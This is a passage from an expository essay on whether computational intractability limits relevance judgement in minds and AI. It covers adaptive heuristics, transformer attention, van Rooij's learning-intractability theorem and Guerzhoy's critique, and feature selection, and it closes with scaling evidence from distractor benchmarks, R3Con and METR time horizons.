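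These thresholds apply to the worst networks, and some restrictions on the network help much more than others. Buhai and colleagues studied networks in which each point has at most d lines. They found a fast method whose guarantee is slightly above 87.8 per cent, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/d, and proved that no fast method can do much better. So limiting how many conflicts each belief has improves the guarantee only a little. But if the network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing, a fast method finds the best division exactly.

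A restriction can also make one version of a problem easy and leave another hard. If every clause has at most two variables, there is a fast method for deciding whether all the clauses can be true together. But van Rooij and colleagues note that making as many of them true as possible is still NP-hard. A theorist who proposes a restriction therefore also has to prove that it makes the function in question tractable.

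### Whether evolution can find good heuristics

Gigerenzer avoids intractable functions from the start. He holds that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules that work well in the environments where they use them. A spectator who expects the more famous tennis player to win uses almost no information and is usually right. Such rules are plainly feasible to apply, but it is harder to explain how people came to have good ones and to use them in the right environments.

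*Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) and *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) argue that finding a good toolbox is itself intractable. In the model used by Rich and colleagues, each heuristic is an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action. The person takes the action for the first cue that is present, or a default action if none is. Another list of the same kind determines which heuristic the person uses. The environment is a table that shows, for each situation, which events occur and which actions would be satisfactory. The task is to find a toolbox that produces satisfactory actions often enough.

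Rich and colleagues report that no feasible process, whether natural selection, learning, cultural change or any mixture of them, can guarantee even an adequate toolbox in every environment. This holds even if the environment evolves along with the toolbox. Their 2020 paper extends the criticism to the theory that minds make the best use of limited computing resources and the theory that minds consist of many specialised modules. Both theories rely on evolution to produce a mind that works fast, so evolution would have to solve the intractable problem.

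A simple case shows why the problem is hard. Suppose an animal must flee when danger is near and stay when there are no warning signs. Each dangerous situation has exactly two signs, such as a certain smell and a certain shadow. A list of k signs can guide the animal correctly every time only if it includes at least one sign from each dangerous pair. Finding such a list is the same problem as choosing k guests to remove from a party so that no quarrelling pair is left, which is NP-hard.

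However, evolution does not have to produce the shortest list. Suppose that whenever the list misses a danger, the animal or its descendants add both signs that were present. The final list has at most twice as many signs as necessary, because any list that catches every danger must include at least one sign from each of those pairs. This takes very little computation. Another of OpenAI's 2026 proofs shows that, for any fixed factor below two, guaranteeing a list within that factor of the minimum is NP-hard. In this example, then, finding the shortest list is infeasible, but finding a longer one that catches every danger is easy. Rich and colleagues' result is stronger because it also covers toolboxes that are merely adequate. But their toolboxes choose among many actions, and the result concerns what can be guaranteed across all environments.

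The number of possible toolboxes is less of an obstacle than it seems. *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (Van Rooij, 2018) calculates that, in an environment with 10 events and 50 actions, a toolbox with three heuristics of three cues each has about 10²⁷ possible versions. Getting five particular cues and three particular actions right is enough to act correctly half the time, which leaves about 10¹⁰ combinations.

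Natural selection could find the eight parts in stages. Getting the first two cues and the first action right gives the correct action in a quarter of all situations, and these three parts have only 5,000 combinations. If animals with this partial toolbox leave more offspring, selection can keep it and improve the rest. The next cue and action have 500 combinations, and the last three parts have another 5,000, for a total of 10,500 trials instead of 10¹⁰. The calculation assumes that each event is present half the time. If the events are much rarer, the first correct action may improve the animal's choices in only 1 per cent of situations, and selection for the partial toolbox is much weaker.

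Step-by-step improvement can fail if a cue is useful only in combination with others, since selection then does not favor it until the others are in place. The intractability result implies that there are environments in which every fast process fails, including this one, but it does not show how common they are. Evolution does not guarantee success either, as most species that ever lived are extinct. The animals we can study are descended from those whose rules suited their surroundings, and some of their ancestors moved to places where their existing rules worked better.

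Rich and colleagues think that, without further assumptions, it would have taken extraordinary luck to evolve an adaptive toolbox, though they do not claim that people lack one. The claim about luck overstates what intractability implies, because a problem can be NP-hard in general but easy in the environments where animals live. They are right, however, that the theory is incomplete. To complete it, Gigerenzer's supporters would have to show that partly correct toolboxes are useful in real environments, for example by measuring how much an animal gains from each additional cue.

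## Whether judging relevance can be learned from data

Natural selection takes many generations to find good rules for what to attend to. A neural network can learn such rules from examples. Silver and colleagues, for instance, trained one on small tasks to predict which objects a planner should consider. A hardness theorem could limit either what a trained network can compute or what training can find.

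### How attention weighs the input

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers. Nearly all use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. The transformer's central operation, attention, calculates how much each token should count in interpreting each of the others.

For every token, the network computes three new lists. The query and the key serve to compare tokens, and the value carries the content that a token contributes. The network gets these lists by multiplying the token's numbers by weights that it has learned in training. If Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key, the formula is:

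Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

To compare a query with a key, the network multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. It divides this score by √d, where d is the length of each list, because long lists would otherwise produce scores so large that one token would get almost all the weight. The softmax step then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

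This example uses three tokens, "river", "bank" and "yesterday", with invented numbers. The query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. In each value, the first number stands for water and the second for money.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 67% | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | (0.5, 0.5) |
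| yesterday | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | (0, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is about (0.79, 0.12). On its own, "bank" was split evenly between water and money, but next to "river" it is mostly about water. In a real network, individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

This calculation compares every token's query with every token's key instead of searching through subsets of tokens. With n tokens, it makes n² comparisons, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. A text of 1,000 tokens requires a million comparisons, and one of a million tokens requires a trillion. Long documents require a lot of computation, but the amount grows polynomially, whereas 1,000 tokens form about 10³⁰¹ different subsets. The weights also require no sequential processing, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), so a chip can compute many of them at once.

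One attention step compares tokens only in pairs, and in Chow's football example no single pair of facts is enough. Transformers therefore run several attention modules side by side and stack many layers of them. One layer might combine the name of the friend's team with the news that it won, and a later layer could compare that combination with what the text says about the friend's drinking.

Dennett's robot R2D1 failed because it went through everything it knew, and attention likewise goes through every token in the input. This is practical for attention because each comparison takes perhaps a hundred multiplications, while R2D1 had to deduce each implication before labelling it relevant or irrelevant.

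A token can have a large attention weight and make no difference to the result, because later layers may discard what it contributed. An attention weight therefore doesn't measure relevance in Kwisthout's sense. The network should be judged by whether its final answer is right.

### What P ≠ NP implies for a trained network

Suppose someone trains a transformer to decide whether a variable is relevant to a formula. If the network accepts formulas of any length and runs in polynomial time, it is a polynomial-time algorithm, even though its weights were learned. So if P differs from NP, it must answer some relevance questions wrongly. Letting it write out its reasoning first doesn't change this, as long as the number of tokens is also polynomial. A model that wrote exponentially many tokens could work through every row of Kwisthout's table, but it would take exponential time.

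The theorem does not strictly apply to any real model, because a model with a maximum input length can receive only finitely many formulas. A company might build a larger network each time it wanted to handle longer inputs. Proving that such a series of networks must make mistakes requires a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, because each network could store information that no single fast program could compute.

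Neither conjecture implies anything about how often a network errs on ordinary questions, which could be once in a trillion cases or half the time.

### The claim that learning is itself intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument, this one about training, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They hold that it is intractable to produce, from examples, a program whose behaviour is even slightly human-like. They apply this to all of cognition and to single capacities such as reasoning and problem-solving, so it would cover human judgements of relevance.

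They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as time allows of situations paired with what people did in them. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Situations and behaviours are strings of binary digits, and n is the length of a situation. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

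Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. Picking a behaviour at random succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1 divided by some fixed power of n, and the method has to reach this margin in only a similarly small share of attempts. For example, if there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and the margin is 1/n, a program for situations of 100 digits needs to be right only 51 per cent of the time.

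The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples from an unknown source, each consisting of a string x and a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts the label, or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that this is intractable, provided that some problem in NP cannot be solved by any fast program, even one that uses randomness.

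Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as a situation and the label as what a person did, then run it many times with K set to k and test each resulting program on fresh examples. Some run should produce a program that beats chance if a short perfect program exists, and no run can if none exists. With a margin of one percentage point and a method that works once in 100 attempts, 500 runs with 200,000 test examples each would give the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there is no such method.

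From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable. They add that any system that engineers can build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks.

### Which sources of examples the theorem covers

Guerzhoy's central objection, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), is that nothing in the proof requires the examples to have anything to do with people. The examples come from human behaviour when the problem is introduced, but the reduction needs a method that works for every source a fast program can sample from.

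Guerzhoy shows the effect by substitution. One could replace human behaviour throughout the proof with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which neural networks had learned to recognise objects by 2012, or even with pictures sorted into dark and light. The proof would then show that learning to tell dark pictures from light ones is intractable, which is absurd.

The theorem is sound for arbitrary sources, but it shows only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy points out that this has been well known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Secret codes are the clearest case. Suppose the label is one digit of the encrypted form of x. Anyone with the key can predict the label with a short program, but if the code is secure, no fast method can learn from examples to predict it better than chance.

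Human behaviour has far more pattern than an encrypted message. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. Each of these regularities rules out many of the data sources that are hard to learn from.

A possible defence of the theorem is that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms. If the examples included the intermediate steps on the paper, learning could become much easier. If they left out the secret key, the task would be unnatural, and a machine that failed to predict the encrypted message would be no less human-like, because another person could not predict it either.

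The length limit K looks like a second weak point, because the proof excludes only programs up to that limit and an engineer wouldn't mind a network ten times as large as necessary. But the limit is difficult to remove. As noted in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that if certain standard kinds of reduction could derive a hardness result without the limit from NP-hardness, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes, each containing the one before, that starts with P and NP and continues with Σ₂ᴾ. A collapse would mean that all the classes above some level are the same, which most experts do not expect.

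But the secret code example works without the length limit. If secure codes exist, no fast method can learn from every source, however large its programs. So the limit matters little to the dispute, and the conclusion about AI depends almost entirely on the inference from arbitrary sources to human behaviour.

Restating the theorem for human behaviour alone would not repair it, because a single source of examples, like a single instance of a problem, cannot be hard in the technical sense. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program within the limit behaves in a human-like way. A "learning method" that ignored its examples and printed this program would be fast and correct. This does not help an engineer, since nobody knows the program, but it means that a hardness theorem has to cover a whole class of sources. To apply to AI, the theorem would need a class that includes human behaviour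 but not every secret code, and someone would have to prove that learning is still hard within that class.

Guerzhoy thinks such a proof faces two main obstacles. It would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and it would have to account for the fact that every learning method favours some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which works very well on photographs but is useless for breaking codes. He argues that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, and does not claim to have shown that it is.

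The low standard of success also makes it hard to support van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet it. A 20-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms. Even if a billion billion were acceptable, a random choice would succeed only once in 10⁶² attempts, so a chatbot that gave one acceptable reply in a hundred would be far above chance. They could answer that the theorem concerns situations whose length grows without limit, but then it does not imply that any particular system fails on situations of the length it actually encounters.

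### The dispute in 2026

In 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun would die out before machine learning produced human-level AI. They did not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, which appeared the same year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they appeal to. Many are about what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they seem to be about what it could ever compute. Guerzhoy reads Fodor's argument from the frame problem as a claim that human-level cognition may be intractable, since Fodor does not claim that people always solve the problem exactly.

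Guerzhoy also argues that anyone who believes no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language must explain how it arose on Earth. He writes that either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. But evolution may instead have faced an easy case of a problem that is intractable in general. The existence of people therefore shows that some process can produce a good judge of relevance, but not that training on text can, or how much computation such training would take.

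### Learning without the smallest set of features

Feature selection is the task of choosing which columns, or features, of a data table to use for predictions. A set of features is adequate if no two examples with different labels have the same values for every feature in the set. Scott Davies and Stuart Russell proved in 1994 that deciding whether a table has an adequate set of at most k features is NP-complete. An animal that needs a short list of warning signs faces a special case of this problem.

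Practitioners want good predictions on new examples and rarely need the smallest set of features to get them. A few superfluous features do little harm if the model gives them small weights. Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996 to penalise the total size of the weights, instead of the number of features, in models that add up weighted features. Computers can find the best weights under this penalty quickly, and many of those weights are exactly zero. The features with nonzero weights usually form a small set, though not always the smallest.

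A method called Winnow, which Nick Littlestone published in 1988, shows how well a learner can cope with irrelevant facts. Suppose there are a million facts, each true or false in any given case, and the right answer is "yes" whenever at least one of five particular facts is true. The learner does not know which five. It proceeds as follows:

1. Give every fact a weight of 1.
2. In each case, add up the weights of the facts that are true, and answer "yes" if the total exceeds 500,000.
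3. After a wrong "no", double the weights of the facts that were true in that case.
4. After a wrong "yes", set the weights of those facts to zero.

The learner never sets a relevant fact's weight to zero, because the right answer is "yes" whenever such a fact is true. Every wrong "no" doubles the weight of at least one relevant fact, and after 19 doublings that fact is enough to produce a "yes" alone. With five relevant facts, the learner can therefore give at most 95 wrong "no" answers. Each of them adds at most 500,000 to the sum of all the weights, which starts at a million, and each wrong "yes" removes more than 500,000. Wrong "yes" answers can therefore outnumber wrong "no" answers by at most one, so the learner makes fewer than 200 mistakes, however many cases it sees. It may never identify the five facts exactly, since an irrelevant fact that causes no mistakes can keep its weight.

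Winnow succeeds because each relevant fact affects the answer by itself. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 facts, each true half the time, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of ten particular facts are true. Any nine of the ten reveal nothing about the answer, so a learner that strengthens facts one at a time cannot tell which ones matter, and there are far too many sets of ten to try them all. A program can still find the ten by solving a system of equations if the examples contain no errors, but this method fails if one label in ten is wrong. Cryptographers have designed codes on the assumption that problems of this kind are hard.

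Fodor's claim that beliefs matter only in combination threatens learning if everyday connections are like this second case. Chow's football example is less of a problem, because someone who opened the fridge after enough games would notice that there was less beer whenever a certain team had won, even without knowing that the friend supported that team.

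## Whether scale outgrows the limits

A larger trained network may judge relevance correctly where a smaller one fails. AI developers have relied heavily on scale, meaning more computation, more data and larger models. Whether scale can overcome an intractable problem depends on how a system uses the extra computation.

### What a thousand times the computation buys

Exhaustive search gains very little from a faster machine. The table shows how much larger an input a program can handle in the same time with more computing power. The second row uses Hertli's bound for 3-SAT.

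| Steps needed | 1,000 times the computation | 1 million times | 1 billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 10 more variables | 20 more | 30 more |
| 1.308ⁿ | 26 more variables | 51 more | 77 more |
| n³ | 10 times as many variables | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| n² | 32 times as many variables | 1,000 times | 32,000 times |

If a company doubled its computing power every six months, exhaustive search could handle two more variables each year. Refuting the exponential time hypothesis does not change this for any problem a computer could store.

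A better heuristic can gain far more. The delivery formula with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12, meaning that once those 12 have the right values, the rest are easy to settle. Suppose a trained network produces a shortlist of 40 variables that includes all 12. Trying every setting of the shortlist takes about 18 minutes at a billion settings a second. If further training cuts the shortlist to 20 variables, the search takes a millisecond. That is the same speedup as using a machine a million times faster, provided that the shortlist still contains the whole backdoor. Researchers have to measure how much shorter or more reliable such lists become as networks grow, because no theorem predicts it.

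### Small advantages and large returns

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued from complexity that AI could not improve itself explosively. His example assumes that the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then put in twice the effort, but would design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself.

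Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to arguments of this type. Gwern points out that the AI in Naam's example could easily copy itself, producing a mind 100 per cent as intelligent. The essay then sets out the general argument in steps. Most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. This brings only slightly larger rewards, which add up to little in the long run. The argument fails if any step is false, and Gwern thinks they are all doubtful or false.

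Gwern disputes the first step by citing the travelling salesman problem, the NP-hard task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Programs have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007, a program had found a world tour of 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

People can also sometimes change the task. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. The people who paint the lines remove most of what the robot would otherwise have to consider when judging relevance.

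The claim that the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases leaves out what Gwern calls constant factors, such as the speed of the machine. Two agents can face the same growth rate even if one is a million times faster. As the table shows, that advantage is slight if the work grows as 2ⁿ but enormous if it grows as n².

Small advantages can also bring large rewards in competition. Gwern's example is chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the results of their games. The program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016, while the world champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. Komodo should therefore score about 94 per cent of the points in single games and, if we ignore draws, win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A company that plans its deliveries 1 or 2 per cent better than its rivals can likewise gain a lot if its profit is only a few per cent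 of its revenue.

The chess example is only partly about relevance. Everything that can affect a chess game is on the board or in the rules, and a programmer has already put it into the program, so extra speed goes into looking further ahead. Extra speed would help much less with the problem of the chessboard and the dominoes. A standard solver running a thousand times faster could manage only a slightly larger board, while a program that counted the colours of the squares would finish at once.

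A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* defends complexity theory as a rough guide to what is difficult, especially when it measures how hard it is to approximate an answer in the average case. That measure would be a better guide to everyday relevance than the worst case, but nobody has worked it out, because it depends on which cases come up. Gwern concedes that resources limit any AI. However, deriving a limit on what an AI could achieve would require tracing how computation affects performance on many tasks, and how that performance affects the outcomes people care about.

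### Proofs without a fast method for finding them

Mathematics is a test of how far heuristics can go. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, so if P equalled NP, a fast program could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. P versus NP is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and complexity theorists have suggested that a proof of P = NP would help to solve the other six.

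In 2022 Fortnow argued that machine learning was bringing most of the benefits of P = NP while leaving secret codes secure, a future he called Optiland. He thought AI that could fill in the details of his proofs was still a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) admitted that he had not imagined AI finding the proofs itself. He now finds it hard to name a practical problem, other than breaking codes, that still needs P = NP.

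Codes are an exception because cryptographers design them to leave no pattern that a heuristic could use. Adding one binary digit to a key doubles the work of trying every key, so lengthening the key can easily offset even a vast increase in computing power. Usually nobody designs a planner's problems this way, although an opponent could try to create hard ones.

The mathematical results also show how often a powerful heuristic fails. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which a model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that this was under 10 per cent of the problems the model had received. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The rate was therefore about 9 per cent.

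Nine per cent is a lot for problems that experts had left unsolved, and more attempts might have raised it. Each proof required choosing the helpful facts from everything known in mathematics. In these cases the model found connections that specialists had missed, which is evidence against the idea that no feasible procedure can do such searches.

But a mathematician has an advantage that most planners lack, because if a proof relies on the wrong facts, some step fails and a proof checker can detect it. Someone cooking for Granny has no such check to catch a mistake about the veal. The failures on the other 90 per cent of problems are also to be expected from a method with no guarantee, and they do not show that a larger model could not solve those problems.

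Van Rooij and colleagues want theorists to specify the inputs on which a heuristic is correct, so they would object to generalizing from such successes to new cases. A system may do well because its tests are small or resemble its training examples. Its success then gives little reason to expect the same on inputs that are larger or contain unfamiliar material. One way to test whether the success carries over is to add irrelevant material to questions the system can already answer.

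### Adding sentences that do not matter

Early tests used arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. In one of these, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. If the problem also mentions that five of the eggs are slightly smaller than the others, the answer is still $18, but a system that subtracts those five eggs answers $8.

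In 2023 Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to such problems, which often confused the models of the time, according to *GSM-SEM* (2026). In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that seemed to call for a calculation, and accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. They concluded that language models match patterns and do not really reason.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the source of the error inside Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024. They found that it processes a word problem in four stages. The early layers remove names and other details of the story. Later layers determine which operations to perform, then fill in the numbers, then calculate. To find which layers determine the operations, they copied the network's internal state from one problem into a problem that needed an extra step, and observed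 at which layer this changed the answer.

The irrelevant clause caused errors at the stage where the network chooses operations. Some attention modules pushed towards the wrong plan and others pushed against it. Strengthening the second group corrected 51 per cent of the failures without retraining. Disabling either group ruined the network's accuracy on problems it normally solved. The network therefore seems to have had much of what it needed to reject the clause, but the modules that opposed the wrong plan were too weak. This fault is more specific than an inability to reason, and training might repair it.

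Newer models still made such mistakes in 2025. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20 per cent accuracy when school problems in Bangla contained two irrelevant facts. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also uses Bangla, standard models lost up to 40.7 percentage points. Models trained to reason at length used about five times as many tokens and lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, so the extra computation reduced the problem but did not remove it. Models see less Bangla than English in training, so part of the weakness may come from the language.

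### Adding whole documents

In practice, an agent is more likely to encounter an irrelevant document than a stray sentence about eggs. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 11 sets of questions. They gave each question under four conditions: alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat, and with a "hard" distractor, a text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Each condition had 2,766 examples. The table gives some results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in per cent.

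| Task | Question alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Difficult science questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Questions that draw on several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Customer service for a shop, using software tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

The distractors did the most harm where the model had to find its evidence among other texts, and little harm in mathematics, where a question contains everything needed to answer it. The model may fail partly because it mistakes a text written to resemble the question for evidence.

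Lee and colleagues report that hard distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score by 38 per cent and that of a small DeepSeek model by 81 per cent. They averaged scores with the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest ones. With an ordinary average, the falls are 29 and 45 per cent. These are still large, but most of the 81 per cent fall comes from one task, on which the small model's score dropped from 10.2 to 0.8 per cent.

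Stronger models were not reliably more robust to distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors, but it lost a larger share of its score to hard ones than the open model gpt-oss-120b, which lost 30 per cent. Giving models tools and several steps of planning improved their results on clean questions but worsened their results on noisy ones, because an early mistake about what was relevant affected later steps.

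Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer in the presence of distractors, whereas the models that reasoned at length in *DAGGER* lost fewer points than the others. Both findings can hold if long reasoning helps a model reject a superfluous number in a short problem but gives it more chances to build on a misleading document. A model may also write more because it is already confused, in which case the length does not cause the drop in accuracy.

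Training can improve a model's learned heuristic for relevance without making the model larger. When Lee and colleagues rewarded one small model for correct answers, its average score with hard distractors rose from 24.6 to 31.5. The score reached 33.4 when they also rewarded reasoning that picked out the helpful information.

The experiments show that, as of 2025, scale had not made models reliable at ignoring irrelevant text. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of the models tested, and the experiments don't show whether these newer models have the same weakness.

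### Reading everything twice

Some researchers have tried to improve how a system organises what it reads without making the model larger. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) based a program called R3Con on Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization. They took from it the idea that what someone learns changes what they then treat as relevant, so a system should reread documents.

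Their example is the task of counting the vampire's victims in *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. One newspaper describes an unidentified corpse tied to the wheel of a ship, with nothing to link it to Dracula. The ship's log, a separate document, ends with the captain's plan to tie his hands to the wheel, and other passages reveal that Dracula was on board. No single document is enough to identify the captain as a victim, as with the football game and the beer in Chow's example.

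R3Con works as follows:

1. A language model reads each document separately and writes a short note on what it contributes to the question.
2. The model reads each document again, this time together with the notes on all the others. It does not see its earlier note on the same document, because that note may have missed something.
3. Using the new notes, the model chooses a way to organise the information, such as a table of deaths with names and causes, and fills it in from the original documents.
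4. A program that can write and run code answers the question from the notes and the organised data.

In the second round, the model reads the newspaper report alongside the note on the ship's log and identifies the corpse as the captain. R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine other methods each missed some of the deaths on the ship.

Theologitis and colleagues then used two benchmarks, CorpusQA and Loong, whose questions require combining information from many financial, academic or other documents. They ran most of the methods on the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

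| Method | Model | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival method | Qwen, 35 billion parameters | 50.8% | 29.0% |
| R3Con | Qwen, 9 billion for CorpusQA, 4 billion for Loong | 54.9% | 30.2% |
| R3Con | Qwen, 35 billion | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| R3Con without notes on relevance | Qwen, 35 billion | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| R3Con without organised data | Qwen, 35 billion | 63.2% | 33.0% |

With the same model, R3Con beat its best rival by about 20 percentage points on CorpusQA and 8 on Loong. Most of the gain came from the notes on relevance, since removing them lowered the scores by 18 and 13 points, respectively. R3Con led by 9 points on questions that required a chain of reasoning and by 2 on those that required finding a single fact. It did no better than the best rival on legal questions.

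Better organisation was thus enough for small models to beat larger ones. The difference in size is smaller than it looks, because the 35-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Size still mattered, since going from the smaller to the larger model within R3Con added another 16 points on CorpusQA and 7 on Loong, nearly as much as better organisation had added.

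A strong enough model can also make up for the lack of a special method. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the Claude Sonnet 5 model, scored 70 per cent on CorpusQA when Theologitis and colleagues gave it only the documents and the question. R3Con scored 71 per cent with a much smaller model and cost $439, compared with $1,625 for Claude Code. Running R3Con with the stronger model would show whether organisation still helps when the model is that good.

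R3Con avoids searching through combinations of documents, but it still reads every document. Suppose there are 100 documents of 10,000 words each, with 100 words of notes on each. The second round then requires reading about 2 million words, which is feasible, unlike searching the roughly 10³⁰ groups that 100 documents can form. With 10,000 documents, the notes alone come to a million words, and the model has to read them with every document, which makes about 10 billion words. The amount of reading therefore grows polynomially, but a planner with a very large memory would still need some way to narrow the documents down first.

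The method can also miss a connection if both halves look unimportant. If the first note on the log leaves out the captain's plan and the note on the newspaper leaves out the corpse, the two facts never reach the model together. More rounds would help only if other documents made one of those facts seem relevant.

### Longer tasks

If judging relevance became unmanageable as tasks grew, AI agents should stop improving at some length of task. The evaluation organisation METR uses a metric called the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced, to measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take people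 two hours, and its own working time may be different.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Exhaustive search could not have produced such growth. Suppose each hour of a task added just one yes-or-no choice and a model tried every combination. Going from one hour to 27 would multiply the computation by 67 million, and the next doubling, to 54 hours, would multiply it by another 134 million. The models must be ignoring nearly all the possible combinations, and on at least half of these tasks they can solve the problem without the ones they ignore.

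The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

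More importantly here, most of the tasks have answers a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error, and an agent can test its work and notice that it has overlooked something. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to areas where answers are harder to check.

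METR's new tasks include some of this harder kind. When models designed tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test depends heavily on knowing which features of a situation matter, and no program can check whether the designer has missed one.

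Results from ordinary work are similarly mixed. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's coding agents perform in its own AI research. The agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

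Naam (2026) returns to the debate with these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and his argument no longer depends on complexity theory. He compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times Google's. He concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice.

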